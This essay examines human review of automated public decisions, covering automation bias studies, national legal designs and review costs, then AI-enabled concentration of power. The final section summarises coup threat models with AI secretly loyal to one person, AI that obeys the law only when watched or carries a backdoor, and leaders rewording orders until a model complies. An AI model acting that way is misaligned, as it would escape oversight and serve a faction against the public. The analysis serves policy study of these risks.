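In *‘Just like I thought’*, an experiment with a realistic mock system for predictive policing, Dutch police officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. Explanations did not affect their trust. Officers who review advice this way could correct what seemed wrong to them, but they would probably miss errors they would have made themselves.

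*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measures how often AI advice misleads medical experts. The experts first judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25 per cent, and then saw an AI estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. Of these, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one, which gives an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent. The rate must be higher when the AI is wrong, because the 560 assessments include many where it was right.

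Automation bias seems to depend a lot on who takes part in the study. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited workers with no stake in the outcome from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Studies of experts doing tasks from their own jobs found much weaker bias or none. A likely reason is that the online workers had little incentive to check the advice. This is only partly reassuring, because a counsellor with four minutes per interview also has good reason to hurry.

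Few experiments seem to have studied officials reviewing text from current language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that automation bias persists with newer AI tools and that its strength appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Draft rulings may pose a particular risk. If explanations can make people trust a wrong score, the fluent reasons in a draft might make a referee trust a wrong ruling.

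### Why reviewers sign

*How Context Matters*, another study of the Polish system, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology also affect how well staff oversee a system. Identifying the cause of poor oversight matters because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about the others.

Lack of time is the most obvious reason reviewers might only sign, but more time may not be enough, because they also need a reason to use it. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make experts more likely to accept bad advice, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

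Many reviewers have a reason not to overrule a program. The Défenseur des droits cites the legal scholar Winston Maxwell, who points out that officials may have to justify departing from a recommendation but not following it. Suppose a Polish counsellor thinks a program's profile is 60 per cent likely to be wrong. Changing it takes time, leaves a record and exposes the counsellor to blame in the 40 per cent of cases where the program was right. If the counsellor accepts it, which takes one click, any mistake will look like the program's.

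Reviewers may also lack the necessary skill. Governments often adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to find the algorithms' mistakes. Green argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one, particularly if the system that made it is hard to understand.

Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time cannot correct an error without the right information. An admissions committee that sees only a ranked list, for example, cannot tell that a candidate ranks near the bottom because some marks are missing.

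Finally, people who use a system that is usually right learn that checking rarely finds an error. Nevada state senator Skip Daly expects this to happen with the benefits tool: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." If 99 results in 100 are correct, an official could check carefully all morning and find nothing. The official is then tempted to stop checking, and so to miss the result that is wrong.

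### When review makes results worse

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of wrong results but overturns 2 per cent of right ones. The table shows the effect on 1,000 results. In the last column, the reviewer is out of practice and corrects only 20 per cent of the wrong results.

| Wrong before review | Corrected | Right results spoiled | Net gain in correct results | Net gain after loss of practice |
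|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 18 | 22 | 2 |
| 50 | 20 | 19 | 1 | −9 |
| 10 | 4 | 20 | −16 | −18 |

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the share of wrong results that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right results that the reviewer overturns. Review reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *f* / (*d* + *f*). In this example, the system must be wrong more than 4.8 per cent of the time for a practised reviewer to help, and more than 9.1 per cent of the time for an unpractised one. The numbers are invented, but the same problem arises for any reviewer who sometimes overturns right results, because a more accurate system leaves fewer errors to correct and more right results to overturn.

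It is less certain that reviewers lose skill through lack of practice. Green cites Lisanne Bainbridge, who argued in 1983 that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and cause skills to deteriorate. She was writing about industrial automation, and benefits work may be different. Still, a referee who has signed drafts for five years will have had little practice at writing rulings.

Reviewers can largely avoid the dilemma if they intervene only when they have evidence the system didn't have, such as the French girl's real marks. If that reduced the share of correct results they wrongly changed from 2 to 0.1 per cent, a practised reviewer would help even when the system was wrong only 0.3 per cent of the time.

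The dilemma also makes the override rate a poor target. Some official guidance treats decisions as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often, and in SCHUFA the EU Court similarly considered how heavily a lender relies on a score. An agency might respond by telling reviewers to disagree more often, but if the system is very accurate, most of the extra overrides would probably be mistakes.

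### Approving the system in advance

Green wants to replace reliance on individual reviewers with "institutional oversight". Before using an algorithm in a high-stakes decision, an agency would have to publish a written justification showing that the use does not cross a red line, as he thinks police facial recognition does, and that the algorithm is reliable enough for that kind of decision. The more discretion the decision requires, the smaller the algorithm's role should be.

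Under this proposal, an agency that planned to use human reviewers would also need experimental evidence that the reviewers improve decisions. It would normally test laypeople first, then the staff who would do the work, and continue monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan. One model for the proposal is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

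The Polish case supports the idea. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) compared the profiling algorithm with the law behind it and found differences that amounted to political decisions. Government policymakers, including the labour ministry, had made many of these decisions out of public view. A counsellor could not have corrected them in a four-minute interview. In 2018 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that parliament should have determined which data the system used, and a later government withdrew the system.

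Institutional oversight has weaknesses too. Green himself calls public participation an "open challenge". Busy councillors can rubber-stamp a long technical report as easily as a clerk can confirm a score, and voters may accept a system that mainly harms an unpopular minority. Staff may check more carefully in an experiment than after two years of routine work. Suppliers often update language models, so agencies would need repeated approvals or a way to decide which updates matter.

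Approval in advance also does little to help someone who receives a wrong result from a generally good system. Even if a council had approved Affelnet after excellent tests, the girl's marks would still have been missing. She got a correction because her parents asked for the data and someone had the power to act on it. Green objects that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask for a review, which is a good reason to help them ask.

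## How can a rule specify who decides and what that person must do?

Legislators have found it much easier to specify who answers for an automated decision than what that person must do. Finnish authorities, for example, must put officials in charge of each automated procedure and record their responsibilities. New York enacted a duty of "meaningful human review" in 2024 but repealed it before it bound any agency.

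Human reviewers often sign decisions without considering the case, so a rule has to do more than require a human reviewer. The table compares six designs by whether an outsider can verify that an official considered the case, whether the official has the time and freedom to refuse, and whether breaking the rule invalidates the decision.

| Design | Who must act | Can an outsider verify it? | Time and freedom to refuse | Is a breach fatal? |
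|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland's 2023 rules | Officials in charge of the procedure, and an official for anything that needs individual judgement | Partly: records show which rules applied and when an official took part | Not specified | Not automatically |
| Spain's Law 40/2015 | A designated public body | Only which body is responsible | Not specified | Not specified |
| Reserved functions | An official, for each reserved decision | Only that an official issued the decision | Not specified | Probably, if no official decided |
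| Canada's directive | An official, for the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Partly: the department publishes its assessment of the system | Training, but no minimum time | Not under the directive |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | People assigned to oversee the system | With difficulty | Power to override, but no minimum time | Not under Article 14 |
| New York's 2024 act, before repeal | Trained reviewers | Partly: reviewers signed an assessment of the system | Power to change the result, but no minimum time | Not specified |

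### Finland's responsible officials

Finland's constitution makes officials responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts, and those who break the law can be prosecuted or sued for damages. Parliament's Constitutional Law Committee therefore demanded that any law on automated decisions preserve this liability. Hirvonen (2023) reports that the government proposed general legislation in September 2022 and the committee gave its opinion the following January. The rules took effect on 1 May 2023, according to the transport agency Traficom.

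The main provision is section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act, which appears in English in Finlex's *Administrative law* (2003). An authority may automate a matter if nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. A human must write the processing rules in advance.

The KEHA Centre, a government agency, uses such rules to issue statements that unemployment benefit decisions rely on. KEHA Centre's *Automated decision-making* (2024), the formal decision to introduce the procedure, allows automation of questions that the law answers clearly, and of some that leave room for interpretation if officials always decide typical cases the same way. Germany's section 35a would not allow this for discretionary decisions. If a jobseeker volunteers a statement at the hearing stage, the matter goes to an official. The agency does not use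 AI that learns.

For at least five years after a case closes, the agency must be able to show which rules determined the outcome and at which stages an official took part. The document also names the head of unit who presented the procedure and the director who approved it. If a faulty rule causes a jobseeker to lose her benefit, an investigator can find the rule and the people who approved it.

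The director approved the rules without considering any particular jobseeker. That is reasonable as long as the automated cases need no individual judgement, but the agency decides which cases those are, and nobody can appeal against the decision to introduce the procedure. The law is meant to preserve personal responsibility, but it requires only decisions made by officials, not automated ones, to name someone the recipient can contact.

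The Finnish rules also have a large gap. According to the registration office PRH, a decision does not count as automated if its system drafts the decision and an officer handles the draft. The 2023 safeguards would therefore not apply to an officer who routinely approved such drafts without reading them, although the officer would remain personally liable.

A breach does not make a Finnish decision void. Under section 50 of the Act, the authority may revoke a decision after a procedural error, but it normally needs the person's consent to replace it with a worse one. Individuals must also be able to demand a full correction free of charge, unless the system granted what they asked for. Under the general law, software may not decide these demands. Customs law has since made an exception that lets Finnish Customs grant a request for review automatically, but only an official may reject one.

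### Spain's responsible bodies and the "reserve of humanity"

Before an authority automates an act, Article 41 of Spain's Law 40/2015 requires it to designate the bodies responsible for the system's specifications, programming, maintenance, supervision and quality control, and for auditing it where appropriate. The authority must also state which body is responsible if someone challenges the result.

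So a Spanish applicant knows which body to sue. But that body may be a directorate with hundreds of staff, and the article does not require any of them to be personally answerable for the program. The article comes close to the weak human-officeholder requirement only because a human normally heads the body.

Spanish law is better at opening the program to inspection. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* describes a 2021 decree that requires authorities to publish their automated acts, with the data and logic behind them. In September 2025 the Supreme Court gave Civio, a non-profit organisation, access to the source code of BOSCO, a program that determines who qualifies for a welfare subsidy. Outsiders can check such code for mistakes, but no similar document would show them whether an official had paid attention.

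The Spanish administrative lawyer Juli Ponce Solé argues for a "reserve of humanity", a rule that would keep some public functions for people. He would apply it mainly to discretionary decisions, because he thinks weighing the interests involved takes empathy and practical judgement that machines lack. Conticelli writes in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals* that regional legislation in Catalonia and Andalusia already suggests a similar limit, under which only decisions without discretion may be fully automatic.

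A reserve is the design under which a breach is most likely to invalidate the decision. If the law reserves permit decisions for an official and software alone refuses a permit, the authorised official has never decided, and a court has a strong reason to annul the refusal. But a reserve specifies only who must decide. An official who signs the software's refusal without reading it has formally complied, and the applicant would have to challenge the refusal under other law, such as the English rule against rubber-stamping.

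### Canada's impact levels

Canada bases its requirements for human involvement mainly on how much harm a decision can do. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to assess each system before using it and place it at one of four levels. The Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* determines the level through 65 questions about risk and 41 about how the department reduces that risk.

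At level I the effects are typically brief and reversible, while at level IV they are irreversible and perpetual. Software may decide alone at levels I and II. At levels III and IV, a human must intervene at specific points in the process and make the final decision. A department's most senior official must approve a level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve a level IV system.

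A test based on impact protects some people whom a test based on discretion misses. Suppose a fixed formula ends a disabled man's home care. The formula leaves no discretion, so Germany's section 35a would let a legislature automate the decision. Canada's directive would probably require a human to make it because the result is so severe. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive also applies when software only assists an officer, so it avoids the gap in Finnish law.

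Departments score their own systems, which gives them a reason to choose answers that produce a low level. The directive reduces this risk by requiring them to publish the results. At level II and above, they must also normally consult outside experts or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. An assistant deputy minister is usually responsible for these steps. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that this official also approve the assessment.

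The directive requires training for staff at the higher levels but sets no minimum time per case. Under the Financial Administration Act, departments and individual employees can face consequences for a breach, but the directive does not make the resulting decision invalid. A man whose care ended without a human decision would have to persuade a court that this breached ordinary administrative law.

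### Duties on the reviewer in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the EU's AI Act, focuses on what human overseers must be able to do. A high-risk system must enable them to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse any result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

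These duties do not yet apply because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the systems listed in Annex III, which include many used for public benefits, policing and migration. The regulation also weakened a separate duty to train staff. Organisations must support their staff's knowledge of AI but need not guarantee any specific level of it (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the competence required by Article 26 will matter more.

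Lawyers disagree about how much Article 14 requires. De Bellis argues in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* that the Act makes fully automated decisions unlawful. This reading goes further than the text, which requires that people be able to oversee a system effectively but not that they approve each result. An official who watches a benefits system and steps in when something looks wrong might satisfy the article without opening most of the files.

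The strictest duty concerns remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a name. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them misses 30 per cent of false matches and their mistakes are independent, only 9 per cent will get past both. The confirmations must be separate because the figure stays at 30 per cent if the second person simply follows the first. A false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation in policing, migration, border control and asylum, but EU or national law may waive the second check in these fields if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

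Enforcement will be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily establish whether oversight is effective. An inspector can check that the stop button works and that reviewers attended a course on automation bias, but will find it much harder to tell whether a busy reviewer was thinking about the case.

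### New York's vanishing review duty

The New York State Legislature's *Legislative oversight of automated decision-making in government act (LOADinG Act)* (2024) would have barred state agencies from using automated systems for benefits, or for other decisions that materially affect people's rights or welfare, without continued human review. Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained to use it and be able to approve, deny or modify its decisions. At least one of them had to sign an impact assessment, which the agency would publish. If the assessment found discriminatory results, the agency had to stop using the system.

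Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act* reports that the governor signed the act in December 2024, with the main provisions due to take effect a year later. In February 2025 the state repealed the review duty, and the sponsor's memorandum described some of the act's provisions as unnecessarily burdensome. A second act partly restored the duty in December 2025, and a third repealed it again two months later.

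A ban on transferring employees' existing duties to AI survived, and it now covers nearly every public employer in the state until July 2028. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank critical of the law, objects that the ban prevents useful automation. The ban may do more to keep humans in government than the review duty would have, since an agency cannot give an AI system the work of a clerk who now decides claims. But it protects the clerk's job without requiring the clerk to read anything, and it does not cover basic rule-based software. Legislators elsewhere are still proposing review duties. An Oklahoma bill filed in January 2026 would require human review of certain AI recommendations in state agencies, according to the state House of Representatives' *Maynard Files Trio of AI Safeguards* (2026).

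### Specifying time, freedom and proof

None of these laws sets a minimum time per case, so the most useful detail comes from non-binding guidance. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* in 2026. The checklist suggests limiting reviewers' workload per shift and giving them no other tasks during review. It also suggests that reviewers be able to halt the whole system without reprisal, and that at least two people independently check decisions with legal effects. Dutch guidance says reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025).

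A legislature could turn much of this into law. A cap of 20 files a day is easy to verify from staffing records, unlike a requirement of "meaningful" review. But a cap alone does not show that anyone read the files, since an official can open a document without reading it. The EDPS checklist therefore also recommends planting errors. If an office inserts 50 wrong results and its reviewers catch 20, an auditor can estimate that they catch about 40 per cent of errors of that kind. This measures the office as a whole and does not prove that anyone considered a particular applicant. Written reasons that answer the applicant's arguments do not prove it either, because a language model can now draft them.

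Courts already annul automated decisions, though usually for breaches of older duties. De Bellis compares how several countries would treat a tax penalty that an algorithm issued without giving reasons. Courts would annul it for the missing reasons under Italian, Spanish and Dutch law, and could annul it for lack of evidence under German law. The challenger would not have to prove that a reviewer was inattentive, which an outsider can seldom do.

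Finland's approach to corrections suggests a rule for dealing with breaches. If someone challenges an unfavourable decision, the authority should have to show from its records that an official with enough time and power considered the case. If it cannot, the person should be able to have the decision set aside. Favourable decisions would stand, because cancelling every decision made in breach would also undo grants on which people had relied.

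### Is proper review affordable?

Officials may object that such rules are unworkable when an agency makes many decisions. If an agency makes 200,000 decisions a year and an official spends 20 minutes on each, the work takes about 66,700 hours, or 42 full-time staff who each work 1,600 hours a year. At €40 an hour, it costs about €2.7 million a year, or €13 per decision. That would be absurd for a parking permit but is small compared with a disability benefit worth €10,000 a year.

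The numbers are much larger for a whole country. The Manhattan Institute cites an estimate that Britain's central government handles about 143 million highly automatable transactions a year, and that saving one minute on each would free 1,200 person-years of work. At that rate, spending 20 minutes on each would take 24,000 person-years. Staff already do much of this work, so part of that figure is time the government would forgo saving rather than added work. But an understaffed agency would still have to make people wait longer, and delay can harm an applicant as much as a mistake.

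The usual reply is to fully review only severe or discretionary decisions and to check a sample of the rest. Suppose officials fully review the agency's 20,000 severe or discretionary decisions and check one in ten of the other 180,000.

| Arrangement | Decisions reviewed | Minutes each | Hours a year | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review of everything | 200,000 | 20 | 66,700 | 42 |
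| Quick look at everything | 200,000 | 4 | 13,300 | 8 |
| Full review of severe or discretionary cases and a 10% sample | 38,000 | 20 | 12,700 | 8 |

The selective arrangement takes slightly less staff time than a four-minute look at every file, and four minutes is about what Polish counsellors had for most interviews. It seems clearly better, because an official with 20 minutes can telephone an employer or read a medical report. But it depends on sorting the cases correctly. If software determines which cases are severe, it also determines whose cases a human reviews, as it largely does in German tax offices. Legislators can avoid this by listing categories that anyone can recognise from the decision itself, such as decisions that end a person's main income.

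Sampling is good at finding common errors but can miss rare ones. If a programming error affects 1,800 of the 180,000 routine decisions, a random sample of one in ten should contain about 180 of the affected decisions, and the agency can then search for the rest. If the error affects only 20 decisions, the sample has a 12 per cent chance of containing none of them. Even if it contains one or two, a reviewer may take them for isolated mistakes. People affected by rare errors will mostly have to find the errors themselves and ask for a correction, so they still need a right to a free correction like Finland's.

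## Do these rules prevent concentrated power when few people command the AI?

Even when a rule specifies which official must decide and gives that official enough time and power, the government can usually choose who holds the office. This is a serious weakness if a few people want to govern through AI, because they can satisfy the rule by appointing one loyal official. To stop them, a country needs several people who can block an order and whom the leader did not choose and cannot quickly replace, but most rules on human decision-makers do not require this.

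### Why rulers need other people

Suppose a president wants the tax agency to audit people who gave money to the opposition. Someone has to compile the list, and others have to open the files, obtain bank records, write the letters and defend the audits in court. Any of them might refuse, work slowly, tell a journalist or pretend to misunderstand the instruction. Rulers have always depended on subordinates in this way. Even a dictator needs supporters, who expect rewards and may leave if the rewards stop.

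Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the act, whereas a reluctant staff may mean that the act never happens.

In Forethought's report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence by letting leaders replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to a single person. They have in mind AI that outperforms top human experts at tasks such as strategic planning and can control robots well enough to replace soldiers completely. They do not expect blind loyalty by default, since many people would press for systems that obey the law. But a head of state usually has a legitimate claim to command the armed forces, and the threat of war could rush the decision about whom the systems should obey. In one of their scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without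 settling which takes priority.

Davidson told Filan in the interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that the chance of such a coup in the United States was about 10 per cent, though he called the number "very made up".

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, describes a way to concentrate power that needs only current technology and leaves officials in their jobs. A White House could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check whether every agency's memos and recommendations match the president's wishes. Rozenshtein estimates that a president can personally attend to at most 20 or 30 issues. The model would supply a presidential opinion on others, such as wetland permits or organic labels, and staff could keep it accurate by checking a sample of its answers with the president.

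Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the Justice Department, thinks the federal workforce has so far been impossible to control in practice because it has nearly three million people. He sees an early sign of change in DOGE's use of a Meta language model to classify employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. He points out that the same technology could search ordinary work messages for signs of disloyalty. It might therefore also find employees who are stalling or talking to journalists.

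The two accounts call for different remedies. A law that required a minimum number of people in government would obstruct the takeover that Forethought fears. It would do much less against Rozenshtein's system, in which the people remain but a machine checks what they write.

### What one loyal official can do

Suppose AI agents now compile the list of donors, obtain the bank records and draft the letters, and a tax commissioner chosen by the president approves each audit. The audits would still be illegal if their purpose was to punish opponents. But the commissioner meets the human-officeholder requirement because he holds a valid office, answers for the result and can overrule the software. He might even read every file closely rather than rubber-stamp it. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, add that AI agents could single out political opponents for audits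 without leaving a record of the decision, which would deprive the donors of their best evidence.

Some of the rules may even help the president. Germany's chain of legitimacy supports control from the top, and Albania's decree on Diella made one man responsible for the system. Such rules ensure that someone can be blamed, but not that anyone involved is independent of the leader.

Having a human to hold responsible is still useful. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) imagine an American prisoner who needs daily medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner insults a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note and stops the medicine. The prisoner can sue a human warden for damages, which the state will probably pay. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the system is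 not legally a "person" and the state may be immune.

Accountability is least useful when a leader's plan to concentrate power succeeds, because blame comes after the act and depends on courts, prosecutors and legislators who are still free to do their jobs. A president who controls them has little to fear from the law. A loyal commissioner also has little to fear, particularly since an American president can pardon federal crimes.

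Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require a human in the loop for critical decisions, but he doubts it would achieve much. The human could end up rubber-stamping the decisions, and the president could veto the law or interpret it narrowly.

### Fifty officials or three

An unlawful order is more likely to succeed when fewer people have to cooperate. Suppose an order needs the cooperation of 50 officials, each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all 50 obey is 0.9 to the power of 50, or about 0.5 per cent, so the order fails 99.5 per cent of the time. If AI does most of the work and only three officials remain, each still with a 10 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all three obey is 0.9 cubed, or about 73 per cent, so the order fails only about 27 per cent of the time.

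The calculation assumes that officials decide independently, which is doubtful. Davidson relies on the scholar Naunihal Singh's theory that soldiers in a coup mainly want to be on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. That is why plotters seize radio stations and announce that they have already won. Some gather the senior commanders, declare that everyone present has agreed, and see whether anyone objects. *The Law of Constitutional Capture*, an article on how democracies fail, similarly argues that officials in general follow the basic rules of a legal system because they expect other officials to follow them.

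Suppose that in seven cases out of ten the officials expect the leader to win, and each has only a 1 per cent chance of refusing. In the other three they expect the leader to lose, and each has a 31 per cent chance of refusing. The average chance is still 10 per cent, but 50 officials now stop the order only 58 per cent of the time.

Leaders can also replace people who refuse. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general resigned rather than comply and his deputy also refused, but the next official in line carried out the order the same evening. But the refusals helped cause a public outcry, the administration had to appoint a new prosecutor, and Nixon resigned the following year.

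There is no reliable historical figure for how often people refuse. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and in each of them enough people must have cooperated or stood aside. Australian officials kept Robodebt running for years despite legal warnings. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, troops entered the parliament building. But various commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*.

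Records of this kind may understate the value of a reluctant staff, because when a leader withholds an order he expects his officials to refuse, historians usually have nothing to count.

A leader can also appoint loyal people from the start, which is much easier with three posts than with 50. The table shows the chance that the unlawful order fails under each assumption.

| Assumption | 50 officials | 3 officials |
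|---|---|---|
| Officials decide independently and one refusal is enough | 99.5% | 27% |
| Officials mostly follow whoever they expect to win | 58% | 22% |
| Officials decide independently, but the leader can replace up to five who refuse | 38% | 0% |
| The leader has picked officials who each refuse only 1% of the time | 39% | 3% |

The numbers are invented, but the larger staff does better in every row. Its advantage would disappear only if all the officials always did the same thing.

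In a coup, however, refusing to take part may not be enough, because refusal stops an order only if the order can't be carried out without the people or machines that refuse. Davidson thinks plotters could win if a tenth of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to them and the rest did nothing during the crisis.

### More people, or more independent ones

One remedy is to require a minimum number of humans for coercive work such as arrests, tax audits and detention. New York's ban on transferring public employees' duties to AI partly has this effect, though its purpose is to protect jobs. For the armed forces, Forethought tentatively suggests banning the use of fully autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens, so that only human soldiers could deal with a domestic uprising. It also raises the idea of putting junior officers in charge of small groups of autonomous weapons,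 so that a general who wanted to use many of them, at home or abroad, would need many officers to cooperate.

A staffing minimum is easy to check, but an agency could easily evade it by keeping 50 people on its payroll while three of them ran the system. The minimum works only if an order cannot take effect without those people. For the tax audits, a law could require a different official to open each batch of 20 cases, so that 1,000 audits would need 50 officials. The law would also have to protect officials from being fired for refusing.

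A few approvers can be an effective check if they are independent. Forethought suggests that several senior officials should have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons, with more approvals for bigger changes in objectives, and that a court might have a veto. The value of this rule depends heavily on who appoints the approvers. In the table, three officials picked for their loyalty stop the order only 3 per cent of the time. A more independent group could have one approver appointed by a court, one appointed by the legislature, and a career official whom the president cannot dismiss. If each independently refused an unlawful order 60 per cent of the time, together they would stop it 94 per cent of the time, nearly as often as the 50 officials in the original calculation.

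This is probably the most promising of the proposals. Like Froomkin's case for dividing executive power among agencies, it relies on people who do not all answer to one leader. But it may be hard to adopt in the United States. Rozenshtein reports that the Supreme Court increasingly accepts unitary executive theory, under which the president must control all executive authority. On that view, it may be unconstitutional to stop the president from dismissing an executive official. Rozenshtein wants lawyers to reconsider the theory because he thinks professional independence and expert dissent may be what protects the country from tyranny.

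### Restrictions and rival suppliers

O'Keefe and colleagues consider whether governments should avoid AI agents or use far fewer of them. They take no firm position but give reasons to doubt that they should. The public would miss out on faster and better services. Governments may also need trusted AI systems to supervise private ones whose actions humans can no longer evaluate unaided. In any case, a complete ban would now mean withdrawing systems already in use. Forethought cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's Claude in the raid on Venezuela's president and to choose targets in Iran.

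Narrower limits seem more realistic. Rozenshtein, like O'Keefe, suggests requiring congressional approval for highly capable AI. He adds that emergency declarations could lapse after 30 or 60 days unless Congress renews them. Forethought's policy list includes a cap on the autonomous force any one person can command.

It also recommends that agencies log all their use of AI, and that software report suspicious behaviour to an oversight body such as a congressional committee. This could partly replace leaks from human staff. An AI agent is unlikely to contact a journalist, but it can keep a much fuller record than a clerk would. The safeguard fails if the leader can switch off the logging or choose who reads the logs.

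Buying AI from several suppliers addresses a different danger, that a company could build a secret loyalty into its product. Davidson suggests letting one company's system control a military robot while another's can shut it down. Forethought warns that this arrangement would be weaker if both companies had used the same developer's AI to design their systems. The arrangement would also do little to restrain a president who gave orders openly, because both systems might be built to obey the president.

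### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose "law-following AI", which is loyal to its principal but refuses illegal actions. They contrast it with "AI henchmen", which break the law whenever that serves their principal. Since the threat of prison cannot restrain an AI, its designers would have to build in a different restraint. AI agents would have legal duties but not necessarily rights. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think the requirement to use law-following AI should apply at least to surveillance, investigations, prosecutions, law enforcement and prisons. Congress could enforce it by refusing to fund an agency's AI agents until the agency had shown through a specified test that they obeyed the law.

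Some developers already aim for something similar. In *Claude's constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith set out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. According to the blogger Belshaw, they compare Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and want Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

A model that refused unlawful orders 95 per cent of the time would be more reliable than most officials. But 1,000 copies of it would not provide 1,000 independent chances of a refusal, because they would tend to respond to the same order in the same way. They would therefore protect the public less than a requirement to get the order past many different people. The leader could also reword the order and try again. If each wording had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, 50 attempts would give the leader a 92 per cent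 chance of succeeding at least once. A human official who received the same improper request 50 times would probably tell someone, so a law-following model needs the logging that Forethought recommends, which would record the repeated attempts.

Existing training methods also give no strong guarantee that an AI agent will follow the law, as O'Keefe and colleagues accept. The agent might obey the law only when it detects that someone is watching, or contain a backdoor that lets a user turn off this restraint with a secret phrase.

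Some of the most valuable human refusals had little to do with illegality. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm, though he could not be certain it was. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) credits human control with helping to avoid nuclear war and questions whether military AI could allow similar disobedience. An AI system that refused only unlawful orders might still carry out a lawful order with disastrous results.

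### Who decides what is unlawful?

In the tax example, auditing 1,000 donors is lawful if neutral criteria happen to select them but unlawful if the president's aim is to punish them. An AI agent that received only the list of names might have no way to tell which was the case.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law Following AI* argues that law is a better guide for machines than morality, partly because it has established procedures for settling disputes about its meaning. That is true in ordinary times, but in a constitutional crisis the president, the courts and the legislature may disagree about whose interpretation counts. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open whether requiring AI agents to follow the law would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch. If it did, and the agents had to accept the president's reading,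 the requirement would do very little to restrain the president.

Forethought considers several other answers and finds problems with all of them. AI systems could follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, but that would give the writers too much power. They could defer to a committee or a court, but then the committee could use them to take over. They could rely on their own reading of the text, but might then accept an unforeseen loophole. Forethought finds it more promising to have the systems predict what a committee acting in good faith would decide. Someone would still have to judge whether the prediction is right.

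A leader can also gain power through lawful steps. Davidson cites Venezuela and Hungary, where governments gradually weakened the checks on their power. An AI system that refused only unlawful orders could help draft a law that packs a court, and would then have to respect that court's rulings.

Too much obedience to the law is also dangerous. Filan points out that American independence was presumably illegal under British law. Davidson concedes that this is a problem, and adds that a government that automates its army has in effect decided in advance which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis. Human soldiers can choose a side when the crisis comes.

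### Lawful orders that never happen

People who can block an unlawful order can often block a lawful one too. If each of 50 officials wrongly refuses a lawful order 1 per cent of the time, and one refusal is enough to stop it, the officials will stop 39 per cent of lawful orders. Voters who elected a government to change tax or policing policy would have good reason to object if officials blocked those changes.

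Slow and obstructive bureaucracies already frustrate elected governments, so giving every official a veto over every order would be a mistake. A better rule would require separate approval only for the most coercive acts and let a court quickly overturn a mistaken refusal. This rule would not affect most government work, including nearly all benefit payments.

Even this limited rule has a drawback. Forethought acknowledges that restrictions may slow the adoption of AI, and that protecting a democracy achieves little if it then loses to a foreign rival. O'Keefe and colleagues likewise expect that a government that holds back may feel forced to follow less scrupulous competitors. The pressure will be strongest in the armed forces, where a commander who has to wait for three approvals may lose to a faster opponent.

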